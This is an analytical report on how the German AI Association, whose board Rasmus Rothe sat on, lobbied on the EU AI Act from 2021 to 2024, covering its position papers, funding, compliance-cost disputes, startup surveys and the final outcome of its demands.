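# Rasmus Rothe and the KI Bundesverband's lobbying on the EU AI Act

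## Rothe, the association and the law

Rasmus Rothe is a computer scientist and investor in Berlin. He co-founded Merantix, a company that builds and finances AI start-ups, and the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association), a lobby group of companies that develop AI. From January 2021 the association lobbied on what became the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Broadly, it wanted a narrower law that would burden small firms less. Rothe sat on the association's board throughout the negotiations and has chaired it since November 2025.

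Rothe studied computer science at Oxford, Princeton and ETH Zurich, where he also took his doctorate. His speaker biography for Berlin Science Week says the doctorate was in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, while Rise of AI's profile, *Dr. Rasmus Rothe*, says it was in computer vision. These descriptions are compatible, because deep learning had by then become the main method for getting computers to interpret images. According to the Rise of AI profile, he also developed an algorithm for estimating people's age from photographs, which has had more than 150 million users.

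Rothe started Merantix with Adrian Locher in 2016; Locher became chief executive and Rothe chief technical officer. Rothe has sat on the KI Bundesverband's board since 16 March 2018, the month the association was founded. Board members are unpaid. The German AI Association's *Board of Directors* lists his responsibilities, which include technology, political work and the association's own development. He kept his seat when the association elected a new board in November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the Act. Four years later, the KI Bundesverband (2025) announced that its members had made him chairman for a term that runs to 2028.

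### The AI Act

In the communication accompanying its proposal, the Europäische Kommission (2021) said it aimed to promote AI and to address the high risks AI can pose to safety and fundamental rights. The Act addresses these risks by classifying AI systems according to what people use them for. For example, the same image-recognition technique can face almost no new duties in a photo album but heavy regulation in a hospital.

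| Risk class | Consequence under the Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose in the EU | Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters |
| High-risk systems | Allowed if the companies involved meet a list of duties | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Systems with transparency duties | Allowed if people learn that they are dealing with AI | A customer-service chatbot |
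| Minimal risk | Almost no new duties | A spam filter |

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must follow separate rules because they cannot know every use of their models in advance. These rules are stricter for the most capable models.

Most of the argument between the association and the lawmakers concerned high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first depends on existing product law and applies when the AI is a listed product, such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that product before sale. The second is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring of individuals and decisions on access to education. A system on that list can avoid the classification if it does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task, but never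 if it profiles people.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, check that the training data suit the purpose, and write technical documentation that an authority can inspect. It must also build the system to keep logs, to let a human oversee it and step in, and to be appropriately accurate and secure. Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. The provider does this check itself for most Annex III uses, but for a medical device, the outside body that already examines the product does it. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

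A deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. But a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes over the provider's duties. The Act also covers companies based elsewhere that sell into the EU.

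The Act took just over three years to pass:

- 21 April 2021: The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position.
- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopted its position. It added duties for foundation models, models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT had appeared about six months earlier.
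- 8 December 2023: Negotiators reached a political deal in the trilogue, the closing talks between Commission, Parliament and Council.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approved the final text.
- 21 May 2024: The Council adopted it.

### What Merantix has at stake

The Act puts no duties on investors as such, but Merantix has a stake in the law through the companies it builds, owns shares in or works for. Rothe described the group's businesses in a 2023 interview, Tech.co's *Inside Merantix, Europe’s All-Encompassing AI Ecosystem*. Merantix had by then built close to ten AI companies and had a venture fund of 35 million dollars. A subsidiary, Merantix Momentum, was developing AI for small and medium-sized businesses. The group also ran the AI Campus in Berlin, where around 90 companies had desks, including Amazon and Volkswagen's AI team, and some events dealt with policy.

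Vara is the clearest example of a Merantix company in a regulated field. It makes software for breast cancer screening, and Rothe, an investor in the company, told Tech.co that a third of Germany's screening centres already used it. Software that informs a diagnosis generally counts as a medical device that an outside body must certify, which makes its AI high-risk under the Act. Vara would then be the provider and the screening centre the deployer, and a radiologist would be the human who can overrule the software.

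The rest of the portfolio Rothe described is more mixed. Cambrium designs proteins and Briink helps companies with reporting on sustainable finance, and neither is an obvious candidate for the high-risk class. Deltia analyses how work flows through factories. Its software could fall under Annex III if a customer used it to monitor and evaluate individual workers, but might well not if the customer only used it to look for bottlenecks. For a company like this, a small change in the product or in the wording of Annex III could decide whether it has to meet the full documentation and testing requirements.

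The law affects Merantix Momentum differently. OpenAI's partner directory entry, *Merantix Momentum*, lists healthcare, financial services and the public sector among the company's industries. When a contractor builds a system to order and the client puts it into use under its own name, the client is normally the provider, but the contractor still has to deliver a system that can comply. As an OpenAI partner, Merantix Momentum also has an interest in how the law treats the large models that other companies build on.

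Merantix has since put more money into such fields. It announced a new fund of €103 million on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Merantix Capital closes a €103m fund to back early-stage European AI*, which puts the first fund at roughly €30 million. The new fund is to make about 40 investments, with half the money going to founders who work with Merantix's own team from the start. Rothe is named as a general partner, one of the people who run the fund, in why.berlin's *Berlin AI Fund Merantix Closes €103M Round* (2026). In *Merantix Capital closes €103M early-stage AI fund focused on European startups*, Laoun lists healthcare and finance among the target sectors. The fund closed too late to explain anyone's lobbying in 2021, but it suggests that the Act has not driven Merantix out of regulated sectors.

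Merantix would not necessarily gain from the weakest possible law, because it has had two kinds of interest in regulation. Very young companies pay for compliance before they have revenue, so an investor in them has an obvious reason to want light obligations. But a company that already holds a medical certificate may even profit from rules that slow down its rivals.

### The association

The KI Bundesverband began as a group of start-ups. Its first position paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), came out in June, three months after the founding. The association then had just over 50 member companies and a board of three: Fabian Beringer, Jörg Bienert and Rothe. More than 40 members wrote the paper as volunteers. The paper already discussed regulation, and one of its nine demands was for sandboxes, in which firms can test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

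The association had about 250 member companies by January 2021 and claimed over 590 by November 2025. The growth is real, but the public figures for "companies" seem to include individual people. In March 2024 the KI Bundesverband's *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) described a network of around 450 AI companies. The association's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2024), listed 439 members at the end of 2023, of whom 40 were individuals.

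For most of the association's history, its members were AI start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms, along with those individuals. A few outside bodies joined as associates, such as the research alliance Cyber Valley in 2023. The general meeting that elected Rothe chairman also changed the statutes to admit companies from other industries that employ their own AI teams. Large firms now need an AI department of at least ten full-time staff to join, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026), and the first to do so included the engine maker Deutz and the coffee retailer Tchibo. The association could therefore fairly present itself as the voice of small AI companies during the negotiations on the Act, but that description fits it less well now.

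Big companies were helping to finance the association's lobbying arm more than two years before the association admitted them as members. The association itself relies on membership fees. For 2023 it declared fees of 80,001 to 90,000 euros (the register works in bands), or roughly 200 euros a member, and no donations or large public grants. But it also owns a non-profit subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, which lobbies on its behalf and has different backers. In the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche lntelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2024), the subsidiary declared four federal grants for 2023, together worth between 660,000 and 700,000 euros, and a donation of 180,001 to 190,000 euros from a foundation, Die KI Stiftung Heilbronn. Its 17 paying members also contributed more in fees than the parent association's 439 members. The largest payers were the broadcaster RTL and the logistics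 group Kühne & Nagel.

The grants were for named projects, including a German language model and an AI campus, and nothing in the register suggests that the subsidiary spent them on lobbying. The lobbying budgets were small. For 2022 the association declared 10,001 to 20,000 euros in the Lobbyregister's *KI Bundesverband e.V* (2023). In 2023, the year of the trilogue, the association spent at most 10,000 euros directly and the subsidiary spent 80,001 to 90,000, with the equivalent of about three full-time staff between them. For 2025 the association declared 70,001 to 80,000 euros in the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026), and the subsidiary declared the same range in the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche lntelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026). These sums are for lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government. They do not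 necessarily include lobbying in Brussels, where the association also belongs to an umbrella group, the European AI Forum.

Two men usually spoke for the association while the EU negotiated the Act. Bienert, its chairman until November 2025, signed the German AI Association's *Position Paper on EU-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which appeared three months before the Commission's proposal. Daniel Abbou, the managing director, commented alongside him when Parliament approved the Act, and the KI Bundesverband (2024) quoted Abbou when the Council adopted it. Bienert came from the data industry and was for a time a partner at the consultancy Alexander Thamm. However, a 2024 event listing, Falling Walls' *Joerg Bienert*, describes him as chief customer officer at Merantix Momentum. If that is right, the chairman was working for Rothe's group at the time, but this is a single listing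 that misspells the company's name.

In 2024 the association named Rothe among the seven people who lobbied for it in person, but it also named every other board member, so the entry is weak evidence of how much of the work he did. He did not always separate his roles at the association and Merantix. When a Bundestag committee held an expert hearing on ChatGPT, he headed his written statement "KI Bundesverband / Merantix" (Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*).

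Other board members also have commercial interests in the Act. Annika von Mutius, on the board by 2024, co-founded Empion, which makes technology for personnel departments, and hiring is on the Annex III list. Andreas Blattmann, who joined in 2025, co-founded Black Forest Labs, a developer of foundation models. Robert Kilian, responsible for regulation, is chief legal officer of the legal-AI company Noxtua and also founded an AI testing business, the kind of firm that might gain customers because of the Act. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed him to its AI Act Advisory Forum, where he represents the association (KI Bundesverband, 2026).

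## Position papers and the startup survey, 2021–2022

The German AI Association at first opposed any general EU law on AI, calling it "not feasible" in its nine-point plan of January 2021. It argued that nobody had defined AI clearly enough for a court to apply the term. Developers rarely label their software as AI, it said, so an authority would have to read a program's code to find out whether the law applied.

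The KI Bundesverband wanted the EU to update the existing rules for cars, healthcare, aviation and other sectors, which already require testing. Only new uses that these rules did not cover well, such as face recognition, would need their own risk classification. The association wrote that companies needed a clear legal framework to attract funding, and it did not oppose regulation as such.

The difficulty of defining AI is a weaker objection than it looks. Product law commonly requires manufacturers to declare what they sell and lets an authority inspect the documents if it has doubts, so nobody has to read every program's code. The association's own plan would also have needed a definition, because someone would have had to decide which new uses counted as AI before assessing their risk.

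### Eleven criteria for new uses

The association proposed eleven criteria for these new uses, covering the training data, the algorithm, the data the finished system receives, and its output or "prediction". It gave creditworthiness and quality control as examples for the last criterion. The table applies all eleven to a bank's simple scorecard, whose result an employee checks, and to a neural network that inspects factory parts and ejects the faulty ones.

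| Criterion | Credit scorecard | Factory inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: fixed or changing | Fixed | Fixed |
| Training data: controlled or open to manipulation | Controlled | Controlled |
| Training data: personal or machine data | Personal (riskier) | Machine |
| Algorithm: trained once or continually | Once | Once |
| Algorithm: explainable or a black box | Explainable | Black box (riskier) |
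| Input data: stable or volatile | Volatile, as incomes vary widely (riskier) | Stable |
| Input data: controlled or open to manipulation | Open, as applicants supply it (riskier) | Controlled |
| Input data: personal or machine data | Personal (riskier) | Machine |
| Output: recommendation or automatic decision | Recommendation | Decision (riskier) |
| Output: data or physical action | Data | Physical action (riskier) |
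| Output: affects people or machines | People (riskier) | Machines |

The bank's scorecard gets five riskier answers and the factory system gets three. But the association gave no weights or threshold, so neither company could tell from this count whether it would face regulation. If the factory retrained its network continually on new images, its system would also have five riskier answers, even though it does not affect anyone's loan.

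Eight of the eleven criteria describe the data or the algorithm, which seems inconsistent with the association's own principle that risk depends on the use and not on the algorithm. No criterion covers how many people a system reaches or whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision, both of which the Commission considered when it drew up its list of high-risk uses.

The association also did not say who would do the evaluating. The Commission considered having each provider assess its own risk against general criteria set out in law, but rejected this because companies would face more uncertainty and higher costs. It chose a list instead, under which credit scoring of individuals is high-risk even if the model is very simple. The list is cruder than the eleven criteria, but a small company can more easily check whether it is covered.

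### Humans as the benchmark

The association also argued that the law should not demand more proof, more efficiency or less bias from software than from a worker following a handbook. Its main example was driving. It said human error causes around 94% of serious crashes, so automated cars could save many lives even if they still crashed sometimes.

This principle guards against banning software for being imperfect when people do worse. If a program misses 10% of tumours and radiologists miss 15%, such a ban makes patients worse off. The driving figure is poor support for the principle, though, because humans do almost all the driving and would be expected to cause most of the crashes. A fair comparison needs crashes per kilometre for people and for software on similar roads.

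The comparison is harder still for many Annex III uses, such as hiring, because equally accurate decision-makers can treat groups very unequally. Suppose a recruiter and a program each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants. The recruiter's errors fall evenly, so everyone runs a 10% risk, while the program's errors all fall on one group of 200 people, half of whom it misjudges. The association's benchmark included freedom from bias, so this program should fail it. But detecting the bias requires measuring errors by group, which takes the kind of testing and record-keeping that the AI Act demands. Few employers have measured their recruiters this way, so there is often no human figure to compare with.

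Biased software can also do more harm than a biased recruiter, who affects applicants at only one company. If hundreds of employers use the same program, it can shut a person out of all of them. That is a good reason to hold the program to a stricter standard than any single recruiter.

### The joint feedback of August 2021

The association stopped arguing against a general law once the Commission had published its proposal. On 6 August 2021 it responded jointly with national AI associations from France, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Slovenia and Croatia. Their response was the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The groups welcomed the risk-based approach but complained that the categories lacked clear definitions. They wrote that small firms would struggle to classify their products without guidelines, and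 that AI developers should help draft these for each industry.

They also thought that the definition of AI covered almost any software, but they wanted the Act's bans and duties to apply to other techniques with the same effect, so that nobody could escape the law by avoiding the listed methods. A narrower definition would exclude ordinary software, but a rule on equivalent effects would cover it again as soon as someone used it to rank job applicants. Together, the two changes would have made the law more consistent, but they would hardly have reduced small firms' obligations in the high-risk areas.

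The Commission had proposed that authorities supervise sandbox trials and give small firms priority access. The associations' boldest request was to let start-ups set up their own sandboxes under a code of conduct, without mandatory supervision, and comply fully with the Act only after finding "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough customers want. Start-ups normally find out whether they have one by selling to real customers. A company with a hiring tool could therefore have sorted real applicants for months, while it knew least about how well the tool worked, before it had to meet the Act's requirements.

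The associations asked for stricter rules on biometric surveillance than the Commission had proposed. The proposal banned the police from identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time, with exceptions. The associations wanted to extend the ban to identification from recordings, to all public authorities and to private companies acting for them, and to drop the exceptions for particular crimes. However, the wider ban would have restricted the state much more than a typical AI start-up.

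### What compliance would cost a small firm

The association also argued in January 2021 that regulation favours large companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many products, while a start-up pays much of the same cost out of a small budget. The association cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), writing that it had hurt small advertising companies relatively more than large ones and that Google and Facebook had gained market share as a result.

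The comparison with the GDPR only partly holds. The GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's expensive duties apply only to high-risk systems. But the general point about size is sound, and the Commission conceded in its impact assessment that small firms would in principle feel the costs more. *AI Act* (2025), an official test by Ireland's Department of Enterprise of the law's effects on small firms, reaches the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that many of them would have no high-risk systems. This is true, but it doesn't reduce the costs for a start-up that does have one.

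The cost of compliance was more contentious. The Commission estimated it at €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000–7,500 if an outside body has to check the system. It calculated the first figure by adding up the cost of work on data, documentation and information for users, which came to almost €11,000, and deducting about a third for things that a careful company does anyway.

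These figures leave out the quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The proposal required every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a new one would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A start-up without a quality management system would therefore pay roughly 30 to 50 times the Commission's headline figure.

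According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended the omission by saying that most companies making AI systems already have quality management. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, who need certificates anyway, but much less so for a new company that makes hiring software.

Some critics exaggerated the Act's cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also estimated that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson call "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*. The center considered even €31 billion incomplete because it left out deterred investment and emigrating founders. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*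 (2021) sets out the center's case.

CEPS replied that the €31 billion came from applying the costs of high-risk systems to all AI investment. The arithmetic supports this. The cost study had put compliance at 17% of development costs for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. The Commission used two market forecasts, and the higher one put AI investment in the EU at about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025; 17% of that is €31 billion. If only a tenth of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the cost falls to about €3 billion, and it falls further if companies already do some of the work.

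The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. It seems to be the highest estimate for setting up quality management plus one year's upkeep, so it is an upper limit for the first year at a company that starts from nothing. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) implied the same figure when he calculated that the cost would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profit by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%. But a company sets up the system only once, and upkeep would take about 7% of that profit in later years. Voss's example firm is also fairly big. The Commission put the average small or medium-sized firm's annual value added at €174,000, less than the lowest estimate for a new quality management system.

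The association was right about start-ups that build high-risk systems and have no quality management yet. How much this mattered for the industry depended on how many such companies there were. Mueller agreed, and told ITIF that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk.

### The AI Act Impact Survey

The Commission had assumed that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, based not on a count but only on the reasoning that such uses would be exceptional. In December 2022 a group of AI organisations published the *AI Act Impact Survey*, which put the share much higher. appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI, started the survey, and the KI Bundesverband and other national AI organisations helped distribute it. Bienert co-signed the foreword.

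The survey covered 113 start-ups in six countries and 15 venture capital firms. Its summary had four main results:

- 33–50% of the start-ups' AI systems would be high-risk.
- Half of the start-ups thought that the Act would slow down AI innovation in Europe.
- 16% of them were considering giving up AI development or moving it out of the EU.
- 73% of the investors expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive.

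appliedAI asked each start-up to put its main product into a risk class, using the Act's annexes as a guide. According to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023), 33% were sure that their product was high-risk and another 15% did not know. The upper end of the range therefore consists largely of unsure companies. Their uncertainty supports the complaint that the categories are vague, but it does not show that their systems were high-risk.

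The 16% figure is also uncertain, because the body of appliedAI's report puts the share at around 12%. Start-ups could tick several boxes, so both numbers could come from the same 17 or 18 answers, which would be about 12% of the 142 answers and about 16% of the 113 companies. The KI Bundesverband published only the higher figure in its summary of the results. Another 16% or so expected the Act to help their business. The answer options were also a little lopsided, because the one labelled "neutral impact" included the statement that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits. Founders who expected the two to balance out had no suitable option.

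The investor result comes from only 15 firms, so 73% means 11 firms. Only 60% of the firms had looked at the Act before, and only superficially. Before giving their views, they also read in the questionnaire that about 38% of start-ups expected to be high-risk and another 17% thought it possible. Some investors saw things differently, including Herman Kienhuis of the AI fund Curiosity, who told Science|Business that the fund was not avoiding high-risk start-ups and that compliance could even be a selling point.

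Half of the 63 start-ups that answered a question on costs gave a figure of about €160,000–330,000, which appliedAI took as support for the official estimates. But the start-ups had just read those estimates in the questionnaire, so many may have repeated them. A more informative reply came from a French start-up, which said it could not estimate the cost because it had four people and nobody in charge of quality.

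The survey is decent evidence that many founders were worried and did not understand the rules, but it is not a reliable measure of what share of AI systems is high-risk. The organisations that distributed it were lobbying on the Act, and worried founders had more reason to answer. appliedAI warned that it had reached only a fraction of Europe's AI start-ups and could not tell how well they knew the law. The results are also hard to compare with the Commission's estimate, which covered all AI applications, not just those of start-ups.

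appliedAI and its partners nevertheless recommended narrowing the criteria until the share came closer to 5–15%. This turned the Commission's forecast into a target. If more start-ups than expected make software for hospitals and personnel departments, that is a reason to recalculate the costs, but it does not make the software any less risky. The partners also thought that exemptions for small firms would not help, because start-ups want to grow and have to plan for full compliance from the beginning.

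appliedAI's interview with a healthcare start-up raises a problem for the association's original plan to rely on existing sector rules. The company was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive-care patients. Under existing medical-device law it expected to pay €300,000–400,000 for certification and to wait around 12 months for the assessment to begin. It was seriously considering switching to creative uses such as music because of the AI Act, but the sector rules alone already cost it as much as the highest estimates for the Act.

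### A later count of German start-ups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a sister organisation of appliedAI, published better evidence in 2026. *Risky Business or Safe Bets* covers 2,451 uses of AI taken from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use under the adopted Act, and human reviewers checked the results. The researchers could not classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the remaining 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

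This is well below the 33–50% that start-ups had reported about themselves in 2022. The sample was different and the law had changed in the meantime, so the drop does not prove that the founders exaggerated. But classification by outsiders is more convincing than self-assessment, even though websites often contain little information about how customers use a product. The human reviewers also lowered the figure, since the language models alone would have classed 197 companies, or 35%, as high-risk.

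The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate of a 5–15% high-risk share does not apply to German AI start-ups. That is probably right for companies, but the Commission was estimating the share of applications. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups averaged about four uses each. If each of the 142 companies classed as high-risk had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the total, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some companies will have several. However, the researchers did not consider the exceptions for Annex III systems that perform only a minor task, so some of the 142 may not be high-risk.

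The share of companies with a high-risk product matters more for start-ups' budgets than the share of applications that are high-risk, because a single such product obliges a company to have a quality management system. The institute cites an estimate that compliance for one product costs €216,000–319,000 in the first year. Median total funding ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the risk classes, so compliance could take roughly a tenth to a fifth of what a typical start-up had raised. Investors had not yet turned away from high-risk companies, which had raised more on average than low-risk ones. However, the funding data date from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, so they cannot show whether the investors' 2022 predictions came true.

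## The final negotiations and the adopted law, 2023–2026

The Commission's 2021 proposal tied duties to particular uses of AI, so it was unclear how it applied to a model that people can use for almost anything. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, the Council added rules for such systems to its version of the law. Under that text, a "general-purpose AI system" that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet high-risk requirements, and the Commission would later work out what form those requirements would take.

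ChatGPT's success then made such models a central issue in the negotiations. In June 2023 Parliament adopted an Article 28b, which put duties on the developers of foundation models regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have to check their training data, meet requirements on performance, security and energy use, and write technical documentation. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* reports that the MEPs gave as their reason the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", meaning the products that other companies build on them.

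### Regulating models or their uses

The association rejected this approach on the day of the vote. In its press release, the KI Bundesverband (2023) accused Parliament of an unfounded fear of new technology. Abbou said that compliance costs and liability risks would endanger European foundation models and give large American companies a further advantage. The association proposed a general duty to label AI-generated content instead.

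Labelling text as machine-written helps protect readers from deception, but it doesn't help a start-up find out whether the model underneath its hiring software favours men. Labelling could therefore replace only a small part of what Parliament wanted.

Later that month Bienert and Abbou signed an open letter for the KI Bundesverband, alongside Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Siemens and the French model developer Mistral AI. The signatories wanted the law to contain only general principles, which an expert body would apply in dialogue with business. That position is hard to reconcile with the association's long-standing complaint that the Act was too vague, because a small company learns less about its duties from general principles than from a list of requirements.

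*Towards the finish line* (2023), the KI Bundesverband's position paper for the trilogue, set out the association's case more fully. It lists Rothe among its authors and includes a short statement by him. The association argued that a model without an intended purpose is not high-risk, and that duties should start when someone deliberately uses it for a high-risk purpose. The most specific objection came from Jonas Andrulis, head of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, who wrote that a developer cannot assess bias or prevent unlawful content without knowing what its customers plan to do, and that Article 28b pushed the customers' responsibility onto the developer. The association also pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment did not cover the new duties, so nobody had properly estimated their cost.

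Even so, the association wanted some regulation of models. Its outline of developers' duties included data governance, tests supervised by a certification authority, documentation for authorities on request, and documented cybersecurity testing. These went well beyond the labelling duty it had proposed a month earlier and overlapped with Parliament's list. The remaining disagreement was largely about how demanding the duties should be and who would be liable.

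Andrulis's argument is strong for risk evaluation but weak for documentation. A developer can't evaluate the risks of a hiring tool that a customer has yet to invent, but only the developer knows what data went into the model. A start-up that builds the hiring tool can test its results, but it can't inspect the original data or repair the model. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, defended documentation duties because companies further down the chain need the information to understand the model and comply with the law. Bruegel also thought that Parliament's duties lacked detail.

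Scale is another argument for regulating developers. In an expert statement to the Bundestag, Muller warned that the field was moving towards a small number of very large models, whose failures could have wide effects. If a thousand products run on one faulty model, it is cheaper and safer for the developer to fix the fault once than for a thousand companies to look for it separately. In a policy brief with 57 further signatories, AI researchers made a similar case for the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* summarises the brief.

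The association's July paper also contains some support for this side. In it, super.AI, a company that extracts information from documents, described how much it depended on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had to hope that OpenAI would comply with the Act in time. If OpenAI did not, super.AI did not know whether it could keep using the model or who would be liable. super.AI presented this as a reason to worry about the Act, but removing OpenAI's duties would have left it just as dependent and with less information.

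### The breakdown of November 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council, sought a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports an unexpected setback in the talks on 9 November, when opponents in a technical committee of the Council objected to any regulation of foundation models. Bareis (2023) names the opposing governments as Germany, France and Italy. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reports that the three governments proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

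The proposal alarmed AI experts. In Atomium's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they appealed to the leaders of the three countries and called the governments' support for self-regulation misguided. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* adds an objection about small firms: the law would bind the many businesses that use models, while the few large companies that make them would regulate themselves.

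On 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) took a position between the two camps. It agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, opposed a special class for models trained with a lot of computing power, and considered existing copyright law sufficient. But it now wanted a defined list of minimum duties for model developers, including documentation for the companies that build on their models.

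The association's reasoning was better than in July. It argued that without documentation, a small company using a model for a high-risk purpose takes on a liability it cannot manage. The company might then buy only from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its legal costs, which would favour the biggest developers over European newcomers. The association acknowledged that users of models outnumber developers and that many of its members were small firms using models. Its interests as a lobby for start-ups therefore conflicted with those of members who built the models.

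The KI Bundesverband broadly opposed tiers, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a rival lobby for small firms, supported them. Its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed that outside bodies assess dominant developers' models, while start-ups' models would face lighter rules. It suggested measuring dominance by computing power and by the number of private and business users.

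The deal of December 2023 kept two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they belong to the upper tier, which covers models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of upper-tier models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against attacks. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also apply other criteria.

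### Definitions, sector law and small firms

The other demands in the July paper would have reduced the number of companies with high-risk duties or the cost of meeting them. The association proposed defining AI as a system whose model comes from training on data. This would have excluded the rule-based spreadsheets that Bienert feared the Act would cover, but also software that rejects loan applicants using hundreds of expert-written rules. The association also wanted to exclude "simply trained systems", which might have exempted a basic credit scorecard. Two years earlier, it had wanted the Act to cover other techniques with the same effect, but its new definition did not include them.

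The association also wanted to narrow Annex III to areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. It argued that classifying all AI in education and employment as high-risk was excessive. It cited retorio, a company that trains employees with AI and video and feared that even a compliance course could count as high-risk. The association welcomed Parliament's extra test of "significant risk" but complained, with some justification, that the definition was circular because it described a significant risk as a risk that is significant. It suggested comparing the system with a human doing the same task, a benchmark it had proposed in 2021.

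The demand to drop uses that sector law already covers was reasonable in principle, but the association targeted the wrong annex. It asked lawmakers to remove medical devices and self-driving cars from Annex III, although AI in such products falls under a separate annex on product law. Cars were also largely outside the Act's direct requirements. A better example came from the consultancy Alexander Thamm, which was developing a sensor to help robots detect people in warehouses and hospitals. It expected the sensor to have to meet both the machinery rules and the AI Act's requirements. Duplicate paperwork would be wasteful here, but the underlying safety checks are justified because a robot can injure a patient its sensor fails to detect.

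The association also thought duties should be more proportionate to a company's size. This would help with the cost problem, but a rejected applicant suffers the same harm from faulty software whatever the size of the company that made it. Public money lowers a small company's costs without lowering the standard, so the association asked for an investment plan to help start-ups comply, along with training and templates.

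The association's most farsighted demand was for faster technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one recognised by the EU) can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate accuracy" means, probably with expensive advisers. The association doubted that standards would be ready within the planned two-year transition, and it wanted the Commission to request them immediately and involve industry experts.

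The Council had proposed to exempt microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, from setting up a quality management system. The association objected, as the 2022 survey report had, that start-ups aim to grow and so would soon lose the exemption.

This is a weak reason to dismiss the exemption. A start-up can afford a quality management system more easily once it has customers, and many start-ups fail before they reach ten employees and would never have to pay for one. In the same July paper, Tina Klüwer of the Berlin start-up centre K.I.E.Z. cites a survey, conducted with the association, in which German AI start-ups had three employees on average, so a typical one would have qualified. The Council's exclusion of companies with partner or linked enterprises was a more serious problem, because it could have ruled out a start-up controlled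 by a company builder such as Merantix.

### What the association got

The table compares the demands of July 2023 with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Adopted Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI to systems trained on data | Excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge | Partly |
| Narrow Annex III, especially education and employment | Keeps both areas, with an exception for minor tasks | Partly |
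| Focus on uses, with modest duties for model developers | Documentation duties for most models and further duties for those with systemic risk | Partly |
| Drop uses covered by sector law | Medical devices and machinery stay in; cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own laws | Partly |
| Scale duties to firm size | Same core requirements, but lower fees and maximum fines, and simpler quality management for microenterprises | Mostly not |
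| Speed up standards | The Commission must request them without undue delay | On paper |
| Fund compliance | Training, guidance and templates, but no compliance fund | Mostly not |

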